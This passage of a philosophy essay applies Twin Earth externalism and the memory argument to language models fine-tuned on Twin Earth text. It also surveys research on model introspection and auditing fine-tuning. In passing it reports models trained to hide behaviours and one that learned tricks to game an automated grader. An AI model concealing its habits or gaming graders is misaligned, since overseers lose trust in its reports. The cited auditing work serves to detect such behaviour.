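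Burge denied that the traveller loses the knowledge. He held that memory is normally preservative, meaning that a causal chain links a recollection to the original thought and preserves its content. The traveller can therefore acquire a concept of twin water and still remember thinking about water. Ludlow objected that externalism doesn't allow anyone to carry a content into surroundings that no longer support it. Kraay answers that this begs the question, because Burge never claimed that a person's present surroundings fix the content of all his thoughts. Kraay thinks Ludlow's later position defeats the memory argument, but he prefers Burge's reply because it lets the traveller remember his earlier thoughts.

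In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Richardson complains that philosophers have ignored scientific research on memory, both in making the memory argument and in replying to it. Richardson defends externalism with findings from basic memory science and expects this approach to replace armchair arguments.

Fine-tuning may not entirely replace what the model learned before the switch. Psychologists have known since Frederic Bartlett's experiments, published in 1932, that people partly reconstruct the past when they remember it, filling gaps with what they now believe. This fits Ludlow's view, because the present contributes to the result. But reconstruction also relies on traces left by the original event, which fits Burge's. An experiment might show how much each contributes to a recollection, but two externalists could accept its results and still disagree about which contribution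 determines what the recollection is about.

### A fact about a lake

The traveller remembers his own earlier thoughts, whereas a model's weights store what it learned from other people's sentences, and it may never have had any thoughts to preserve. Burge's account might still apply, because he argued in "Content Preservation" (1993) that people can also pass on a content intact by telling each other things. The causal chain would then run from the people who wrote the Earth text to the model's output.

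Suppose the model learned during pretraining that Lake Taupo, in New Zealand, is full of water. The Twin Earth text never mentions the lake, so the name still refers to the lake on Earth. After fine-tuning, the model still produces "Lake Taupo is full of water". If its stored facts keep their old content, as Burge's account suggests, the sentence is true. If "water" now refers to twin water wherever the model uses it, as on Ludlow's account, the sentence is false, because Lake Taupo contains no twin water. If the word has a single content covering both liquids, the sentence is true. If the word partly refers to each liquid, the sentence is neither true nor false under Field's rule.

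The name of the lake may switch too. If the Twin Earth text often mentions its own Lake Taupo, the model's sentence may eventually mean that the twin lake is full of twin water, which is true but isn't what the model learned on Earth. Since most texts mention water more often than Lake Taupo, "water" might switch first. On Ludlow's account, the sentence would then be true at the start of fine-tuning, false for a while, and true again at the end, even though the model's output could stay the same throughout.

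On Ludlow's account, fine-tuning on Twin Earth text can make the model's sentences about obscure places false, even though that text never mentions those places. Famous lakes appear in both bodies of text, so their names can switch along with "water", and sentences about them can end up true. The name of a village pond that appears only in the Earth text keeps its old reference while "water" switches, so the model's sentence about the pond becomes false and stays false. This odd result is a good reason to prefer Burge's account for facts about particular places. Goldberg's rule for interpreting the traveller might also avoid the problem, since it sometimes lets reports of particular events on Earth keep their old meaning.

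Most of what the model learned about water is general. For example, both liquids put out wood fires and freeze in winter, so sentences that say water does these things stay true on every view. Even on Ludlow's account, the sentences that become false are mostly those that connect water with particular things on Earth or state its composition.

The control model makes it easier to see what is wrong with the memory argument. (This assumes that models can know things, at least in a loose sense.) In the silent case, the two models have identical weights, so fine-tuning cannot have removed information from only one of them. If the control still knows that Lake Taupo is full of water, the switched model has forgotten nothing in the narrow sense. But if "water" has completely changed its reference in the switched model, that model no longer knows that Lake Taupo is full of water. The memory argument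 then implies that the pretrained model never knew it either. Yet both models started as copies of that pretrained model, and it would be strange if training a copy on Twin Earth text could show that the original had never known what is in the lake.

A defender of the argument might reply that the original model never knew this, whatever the engineers did with the copies. This reply requires denying the original's knowledge just to preserve a platitude about memory. It is easier to accept that fine-tuning can take away a model's knowledge without removing any information.

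A model can therefore lose a fact in more than one way. Fine-tuning may erase the information, or leave it in the weights but stop the model from using it. The retraining experiments by Zheng and colleagues can distinguish these two cases. But no such experiment will reveal the loss if the model still has and uses the information, and only what its words refer to has changed.

If engineers put the Twin Earth training into an adapter, they can also restore the earlier knowledge by switching the adapter off. The model's sentence about Lake Taupo then means what it meant before. Kraay's complaint about luck does not apply here, because the original weights never changed and still connect the sentence to the Earth text.

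### An equivocation that nobody can notice

Preservative memory lets the traveller keep his old knowledge, but it may spoil his reasoning. Boghossian argued this in "Externalism and Inference" (1992), with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* retells. Peter, an opera fan, once saw the tenor Luciano Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo. Someone then moves him to Twin Earth without his knowledge. There he goes on reading interviews and buying albums, but these are now Twin Pavarotti's. After a slow switch, he goes to a concert and reasons as follows:

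1. Pavarotti has swum in Lake Taupo.
2. Last night's singer was Pavarotti.
3. So last night's singer has swum in Lake Taupo.

If Peter's memory is still about the man he saw swimming, and his thought about the concert is about the man he heard, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Peter has equivocated, like someone who argues that a river bank must have a vault because banks have vaults. That person can find the mistake by thinking about what "bank" means, but Peter can't find his by thinking about "Pavarotti", because he believes there is only one Pavarotti.

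Boghossian thinks this threatens the ordinary idea of rationality, on which people are irrational only if they mishandle the information they have, not if they lack information. In his later discussion, he says this distinction traditionally depends on people being able to avoid simple contradictions and fallacies by reflection alone. Peter can't, yet he seems perfectly rational. Faria (2015) points out that when Boghossian calls Peter's inference invalid as a step in his argument against externalism, he is stating what externalists have to accept rather than his own view.

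Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, raises a related problem for Burge, who takes a person's reasons to be rational relations between mental states. If a slow switch can keep someone from knowing whether one of his thoughts supports another, it can keep him from knowing his own reasons.

Stephen Schiffer replied that Peter doesn't equivocate. After the switch, his word "Pavarotti" refers to Twin Pavarotti in both premises, so the inference is valid. But on this view Peter now has a false memory, because Twin Pavarotti never swam in that lake. De Sá Pereira supports this reading by arguing that we should evaluate a whole argument in the context where someone makes it. If a man reasons at two o'clock that it is raining, so he should stay at home, his inference doesn't become invalid when the rain stops at six. But evaluating an argument in one context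 doesn't guarantee that a word refers to the same thing each time, since someone can point at two different cups while saying "that one is bigger than that one". It also seems wrong to call Peter's memory false, because he did see Pavarotti swimming and remembers it in the normal way.

Burge agreed that Peter doesn't equivocate, but explained this by preservative memory. When people reason, they carry a content forward from one step to the next, much as "he" takes its reference from an earlier name in "Pavarotti arrived late and he was tired". If Peter starts from his memory and carries its content forward, his thought about the concert is also about Pavarotti. The inference is valid, but the thought about the concert is false because Peter has mistaken last night's singer for the man he once saw in the lake. In Schiffer's reply, the memory is false instead.

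In another paper, de Sá Pereira objects that on Burge's account, a reasoner can't tell what reasoning he is performing. It's true that Peter can't tell by reflection which singer his argument is about, but externalists have already conceded that the traveller can't distinguish the two contents. The more serious question for Burge is whether every later use of a name must take its reference from the earlier one. Peter's thought about the concert also has a direct source in the man he heard, and it isn't obvious that the earlier use should always determine whom the thought is about.

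Kraay is less worried about equivocation. He compares the traveller with someone who sees Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning and concludes that she has seen two stars. Both names refer to Venus, so her argument is bad although it looks good to her. The same is true of Peter's argument, though he makes the opposite mistake of taking two things for one. We don't usually reject a theory of names because it allows such mistakes.

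### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Suppose that someone asks the switched model what is in Lake Taupo. We will use the stated case, in which the Twin Earth text says that "water" is XYZ, and assume again that this text never mentions the lake. The model writes:

1. Lake Taupo is full of water.
2. Water is XYZ.
3. So Lake Taupo is full of XYZ.

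It learned what is in the lake from Earth text and the formula from Twin Earth text. The conclusion is false however we interpret "water", but the views disagree about where the argument goes wrong:

| What "water" refers to | Lake Taupo is full of water | Water is XYZ | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water in the premise from Earth, twin water in the premise from Twin Earth | true | true | no |
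| Twin water in both | false | true | yes |
| Water in both | true | false | yes |
| Both liquids, in both premises | true | false | yes |
| Partly each liquid, in both premises | neither | neither | yes |

Only the first interpretation makes the model equivocate. It combines the addition view with the idea that each stored fact keeps the content of the text it came from. On Schiffer's reply, both premises are about twin water. On Burge's, both are about water if the model starts with the lake.

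Burge's reply has some basis in how a model works. When the model writes "Water is XYZ", the sentence about the lake is already in the text it is processing, so the earlier "water" can affect how the network processes the later one. This influence could be the link that carries the earlier word's content forward. But when a text mentions a river bank and then a savings bank, the first "bank" can also affect how the network processes the second, even though the two have different meanings. The influence also runs only from earlier words to later ones. If the model had stated the formula first, Burge's reply would seem to make both premises about twin water, and the false premise would be the one about the lake. Which premise is false would then depend on the order of the sentences, which is odd.

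We might fault the model in this example whichever interpretation is right. During pretraining, it also learned that water is H2O. If it can still use that information, it could detect and report the conflict between its two bodies of text, which requires no knowledge of other planets. If fine-tuning has erased the information or made it unusable, the model has reached a false conclusion from what it had left, and we have less to criticise.

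In the silent case there is no disagreement to notice. Suppose a new glue goes on sale after pretraining ends, and the Twin Earth text says that water dissolves it. The model writes that Lake Taupo is full of water and that water dissolves the glue, and concludes that whatever fills Lake Taupo dissolves the glue. If each premise keeps the content it had in its source, the model has equivocated again. This time the conclusion is true, because H2O dissolves whatever XYZ dissolves, so the model's advice about the glue would not mislead anyone who relied on it.

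The control model, which learned about the glue from an identical report on Earth, writes the same argument. Its argument is valid because both premises are about water. The two models have the same weights and perform the same calculations, so it would be unfair to criticise one's reasoning and praise the other's. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria hold that being rational, like being moral, can depend on luck. They could say that the switched model was unlucky, but this doesn't identify anything it should have done differently.

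In *Reply to Otero’s “Boghossian’s Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed”* (2014), Boghossian mentions another way to excuse Peter, which is to judge his inference by its form alone. The inference is valid in a narrow, "syntactic" sense, because in that sense the same thought recurs in both premises. This excuse could also apply to a language model, since "water" enters the network as the same token each time. But "bank" is also the same token whether it refers to a river bank or a financial one, and we would not excuse a model for concluding that a river bank has a vault.

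Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye, whose view Boghossian discusses, offer a better test. They hold that a thinker who equivocates without noticing can still be rational if she reasonably believes her word has only one meaning. A model may not have beliefs about its words, but we can ask whether anything it learned distinguishes the two uses. Much in its training text distinguishes river banks from savings banks, so a model that confuses them has mishandled what it learned. In the silent case, nothing in either body of text distinguishes water from twin water.

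## Can a model find out that its words have switched?

A language model fine-tuned on Twin Earth text might notice that it has had further training, or even work out what the training changed, without learning whether the people who wrote the new text drank H2O or XYZ. Similarly, a patient who wakes up with a fresh scar on his stomach can tell that someone has operated on him, and a scan may show that his appendix is gone, but he needs the paperwork to learn which hospital he was in.

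### Noticing a change

Simply asking a model about its own workings proves little, because it can imitate the many people who describe their thoughts in its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore altered models' internal activity and checked whether their reports changed to match. To get a pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activity when someone asked about dust and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity in a new conversation, in which the model was told that researchers might inject a thought and was asked whether it noticed one.

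Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20 percent of trials at the most favourable settings. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Models that had only been pretrained showed no such ability, which matters for the thought experiment because the switched model, in its simplest form, has learned only to predict text.

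Other results are mixed. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), none of eight models with public weights could report better than chance whether someone had altered their computation. A simple classifier detected the changes from the same internal activity with 75 to 95.8 percent accuracy, so the activity contained information that was missing from the models' answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that yes-or-no questions are misleading with small models, because an injection made them answer yes to almost anything, including factual questions whose answer was no. Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 and not found it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* still reports that models with as few as 2 billion weights did well above chance, and that training improved some of them.

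But an injection is easier to notice than fine-tuning. Lindsey's injection began partway through the prompt, so the model could compare the later words with earlier ones it had processed normally. After fine-tuning, every word in a conversation passes through the changed weights, so there are no normally processed words to compare with.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied a more lasting property, the probability a model assigns to a sentence. They measured the probabilities that 21 models gave to pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and also asked the models which sentence in each pair was better. If a model can introspect, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit those of a very similar model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. Song and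 colleagues found no such advantage, either in this test or when they asked about the next word in a text.

An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), was more encouraging. It reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and adjusted their predictions when researchers changed that behaviour. Song and colleagues object that the other models may have differed from the first ones in many ways, so the first models' better predictions need not involve introspection. Their own test is stricter, and it suits the switched model well because, in the silent case, the control resembles that model as closely as any model could.

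### Describing what the training did

Some fine-tuned models can describe their new habits without any training in self-description. In one experiment from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 500 questions so that its answers used words from a list of 50 arbitrary labels. They then asked it, "What will my first word likely be?" This question wasn't in the training data, but the model had learned to give the right labels. The researchers claim only that when someone asks about a prompt, the model carries over what it learned to say in answer to that prompt. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code described their own code as insecure. Song and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining text may already have linked such code with such descriptions.

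Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter to help a model report what it had been fine-tuned on. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each of which brought up a secret topic only when the prompt began with a certain code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these versions to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. Versions of Qwen3-4B scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter worked even when the prompt did not include the code, but an adapter trained to report the codes themselves failed every time.

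Their other experiment is closer to the switched model's situation. They had a language model invent news headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and write 100 stories around each. They fine-tuned a separate version of Qwen3-4B on each set of stories. A new adapter recovered the headlines with an average score of 4.22, compared with 1.00 for simply asking. This adapter was nearly useless for finding secret topics, and the first adapter was nearly useless for recovering headlines.

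No race took place in Vancouver that day. But if reporters had written the same stories about a real race, fine-tuning would have produced the same weights and the adapter would have given the same headline. The adapter recovers the text's content, which doesn't determine what the text was about.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got one adapter to work much more widely by training it on hundreds of fine-tuned models with many kinds of behaviour. They tested it on 56 models that had hidden habits and had been trained not to reveal them. An automated investigator found the habit 59 percent of the time with the adapter and 53 percent with the next-best tool. The adapter was better at describing what a model did than at explaining why. One model had learned 52 tricks for getting high scores from an automated grader. With the adapter, its answers described 16 of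 them but never mentioned the aim of getting high scores.

An outside investigator can also find traces of fine-tuning without asking the model about itself. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran 33 models on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. When they translated this difference into words, it often revealed the subject. For a model that had learned false claims about baking cakes, the most prominent word was "Culinary".

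An investigating program that had these readings and could give the models five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of them. Without the readings, it identified the aim for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. But the traces seem to arise because every training document is about the same thing, and mixing in ordinary web text mostly removed them. Twin Earth text covers everything that people write about, so it would probably leave only faint traces of this kind. In the silent case, training on more Earth text would leave exactly the same traces.

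### What equal weights rule out

All of these methods work from the weights, or from what the weights make the model do. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the task in a convenient form. A fine-tuned model has the weights

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

where τᵢ is the difference that fine-tuning made, and the model has to answer questions about the change in behaviour that τᵢ represents. In the silent case, the switched model and the control have the same final weights and the same starting weights, so

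τ_switched = θ_switched − θ₀ = θ_control − θ₀ = τ_control

The question of which liquid the new text was about has a different answer for each model, so it cannot be a question about this difference, since any question about this difference has the same answer for both models.

More powerful methods would not help. Take any procedure for deciding whether a model has had Twin Earth text, and suppose that it answers "yes" with probability *p* when we apply it to the switched model. The control has the same weights, so the procedure answers "yes" with probability *p* there too, and this time "yes" is wrong. If we test the two models equally often,

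accuracy = ½ · *p* + ½ · (1 − *p*) = ½

whatever *p* is. We would do as well by tossing a coin. The procedure may involve asking the model to introspect, fitting it with an adapter, comparing it with θ₀ or reading every weight. It may even involve reading all the training text, since the two texts are the same string for string. Nor does it matter how intelligent the model is.

Lindsey's definition of introspection helps explain this result. It requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Suppose the switched model correctly reports that its word "water" refers to twin water. If the same strings had come from Earth, the model would have given the same report and been wrong. The engineers could make the report depend on the facts by adding a sentence about the text's origin to the fine-tuning text.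 The weights would then differ between the two cases, but the switched model would only be repeating what the engineers had added. Lindsey gives a similar example, in which a model correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, because its training taught it to say so.

The two models' words may still refer to different liquids, just as Boghossian's identical coins may differ in value. Only a record of where the models or coins came from could show the difference.

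Strictly speaking, the weights don't record that fine-tuning took place. If the engineers had trained the model on the Earth text and then the Twin Earth text without a pause, using the same settings throughout, they would have ended up with the same weights, and nobody would have called the last part fine-tuning. In practice, anyone who has kept θ₀ can easily tell by comparing it with the new weights. The model can't make this comparison unless somebody gives it access to both sets of weights.

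### When the text names the formula

In the stated case, the switched model and the control have different weights, and one chemistry question is enough to tell them apart. The equal-weights argument still applies when the switched model is compared with a copy fine-tuned on documents that people on Earth made up and that happen to match the Twin Earth text. The remaining question is which of these two training histories is more probable.

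Imagine an auditor with 100 fine-tuned models. Engineers trained 50 on ordinary Earth text, 40 on Twin Earth text and 10 on matching inventions from Earth. She picks one at random, asks what water is made of, and gets the answer "XYZ". This rules out the 50 ordinary models, so

P(Twin Earth text | "XYZ") = 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

If the inventions match the Twin Earth text exactly, she cannot improve on 80 percent by studying the weights.

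In practice, invented text would rarely match so well. A forger would have to write about a whole planet's chemistry, cooking and plumbing and keep all of it consistent with XYZ. If he wrote only documents that kept repeating the false formula, the method of Minder and colleagues would have a good chance of detecting the forgery. The weights can therefore be strong evidence of where the text came from in the stated case.

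But this evidence helps only someone who already takes Twin Earth seriously. The auditor started with 40 models she knew were from there. An investigator who had never heard of Twin Earth would reasonably conclude that somebody had trained the model on nonsense. The switched model is in the same position as this investigator. It may detect that it has learned two formulas for water, but the obvious explanation is that some of its training text was wrong.

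### What a useful record would contain

To find out which liquid the text was about, then, someone needs a record of where the text came from. The record has to come from somebody who could tell the planets apart, such as the crew of the ship that carried the disks. A label that reads "collected on Earth" isn't enough, because people on Twin Earth also call their planet "Earth". In the silent case, the websites would have the same addresses and the articles the same dates. Checksums, the short codes engineers often use to identify files, wouldn't help either, because a computer calculates them from the files' contents, and identical contents give identical checksums.

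For words like "chicory", ordinary records are much more useful. A list of sources showing that a company fine-tuned its model on British cookery sites is good evidence about which salad green the word refers to in the new text. But outsiders often can't get such a list. Goel and colleagues point out that developers often don't publish their fine-tuning data, and that some of it is too large to work with directly.

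Even a perfect record would show only who wrote the text. Whether the model's word now referred to something different would still depend on the theory of reference, because someone who counts uses and someone who looks only at recent history can draw opposite conclusions from the same record.

### Telling the model

Suppose the engineers tell the switched model what they have done. Gibbons concluded that a human traveller who received such news would lose some of what he knew.

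In Gibbons's version, the traveller learns that someone moved him but not when. A friend then asks whether he was thinking about water or twin water last year. To understand the question, he needs separate concepts of the two liquids, which he has not distinguished until now. If he had seen twin water with a purplish glint before he learned this, he would have decided he was wrong last year to think that water never has one. Now that he knows there are two liquids, he would no longer treat a discovery about one as evidence about the other.

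Gibbons argues that both of the traveller's present concepts are therefore new. Last year's concept did not distinguish between the two liquids, and there is no good reason to identify it with one of the new concepts rather than the other. If the friend is asking how the traveller conceived of things last year, the right answer is "neither". His words did refer to one of the liquids, but he would have to investigate the world to find out which. The traveller still knows what he is thinking now, but he can no longer think last year's thought, so he no longer knows what it was. Gibbons holds that he did know until he heard the news.

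It is odd that true information should take away knowledge in this way. A woman who learns that her cousin Vinnie is really two men can surely still recall what she thought as she watched one of them dance. Gibbons's own example of someone seeing bottled water for the first time also suggests a less drastic view. She would normally just give up her belief that water never comes in bottles, but she might instead decide that the word "water" is ambiguous and introduce a second concept for what is in the bottle. It seems natural to say that she also keeps her old concept. The traveller could perhaps do the same if he knew the date of his move, since he could then identify one of his concepts as the one he brought with him.

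Engineers can tell a model that date, down to the exact training update. The model still couldn't sort most of what it knows about "water" by planet, because its weights don't record which text taught it what. But it might learn to distinguish the two liquids from then on. To test this, we could tell it that chemists have seen a purplish glint on twin water and ask whether the lakes on Earth have one too. A model with two concepts should say that the finding about twin water doesn't imply anything about Earth's lakes.

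The control would do just as well on this test if the engineers told it the same story, even though the story would be false in its case. On Gibbons's view, becoming convinced of a switch is enough to replace the old concept, so a false story could stop the control from having the thoughts it had before. This is another reason to prefer the less drastic view.

### Two interpretations and no way to choose

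Sanford Goldberg thought that news of a switch would undermine someone's knowledge of her present thoughts too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, his argument relies on the principle that if someone recognises that her words have more than one relevant interpretation, and she has nothing to decide between them, then she doesn't know what she is saying or thinking. A traveller who has heard about the switches and says "I am thinking that water is scrumptious" knows that this may be about either liquid, and he can't tell which by reflection alone. The principle doesn't apply to a traveller who hasn't heard about the switches, because he doesn't recognise the second interpretation.

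Anthony Brueckner replied in 1999 that the informed traveller lacks only comparative knowledge, which many defenders of externalism had already given up. The traveller's statement about what he is thinking is true on either interpretation, and it may still count as a kind of knowledge. Goldberg answered that the other interpretation is a real possibility for this traveller, and he knows it is, so even someone who thinks we may ignore far-fetched alternatives should require him to rule this one out. Brueckner published a further rebuttal in 2000.

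Goldberg's principle is convincing when the words are someone else's. A cook who finds a recipe for braised chicory, and can't tell whether its author was American or British, doesn't know which vegetable it calls for, even though she can truly say that it calls for chicory. The principle is less convincing for a person's own present thoughts, because people don't normally have to interpret those before they have them, and Brueckner's reply is strongest there.

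A language model falls somewhere between these cases. Each sentence it writes becomes part of the text it processes, along with whatever the user typed. If someone asks what it meant by "water" three answers ago, it has to interpret the transcript much as the cook interprets the recipe. Goldberg seems right about those earlier answers, even if Brueckner is right about the sentence the model is producing now.

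Good records would not necessarily satisfy Goldberg. A model that knows exactly which text came from Twin Earth still has to work out how that text changed what its word refers to, and philosophers disagree about that. If their disagreement leaves both interpretations open, then neither the model nor its engineers know what it means by "water". That seems too strict, because philosophers disagree about human words in the same way, and most people would not accept that this stops a traveller who knows all the facts about his journey from knowing what he is saying. Perhaps the principle should apply only to someone who is missing facts about their own case, as Goldberg's traveller is.

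### Deciding what to mean

People often resolve an ambiguity by choosing what a word will mean, as lawyers do when they define the terms of a contract. An informed model could try this by writing "From now on, I will use 'water' for H2O." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge allowed that a person who lived alone in a place without water might still acquire the concept of water by theorising about the H2O molecule. A model that has learned chemistry could perhaps do the same, as long as its words "hydrogen" and "oxygen" have not switched too.

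In the silent case, the model has no formula to use, but it could use a description, such as "By 'water' I mean the liquid that the people who wrote my pretraining text drank." For both the switched model and the control, that liquid is H2O, although neither could identify it as H2O. If both models instead used the description "the liquid that the people who wrote my most recent training text drank," the switched model's word would refer to XYZ and the control's to H2O.

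People who deny that models have intentions will also deny that a model can decide what its words mean. But its engineers can decide for it by placing a definition at the start of every conversation. Unless they keep doing this or train the model on the definition, it will lapse when the conversation ends. The model also has to keep using the definition after stating it. Suppose it defines "water" as the liquid drunk by the people who wrote its original training text, and then tells someone on Twin Earth that there is water in her kitchen tap. It has either made a mistake about the tap or stopped using its definition, and its later answers may not show which. A new definition also doesn't change what the model meant in its earlier answers.

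Deference may be more practical. The model or its engineers could specify that it uses "water" for whatever the person it is talking to uses it for. Its advice to a gardener on Earth would then be about H2O, and its advice to a plumber on Twin Earth would be about XYZ, even if the model did not know which planet either of them was on. The switched model and the control would also refer to the same liquid whenever they talked to the same person, despite their different histories. The arrangement fails if the gardener and the plumber join the same conversation, because there is no single usage to follow.

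It also leaves the model as ignorant as before about which liquid it is discussing. The model would mean what the gardener means by the word, but could not say what the liquid is made of. Putnam knew little more about elms, yet he could still use the word "elm" to refer to them, for example when ordering one from a nursery.
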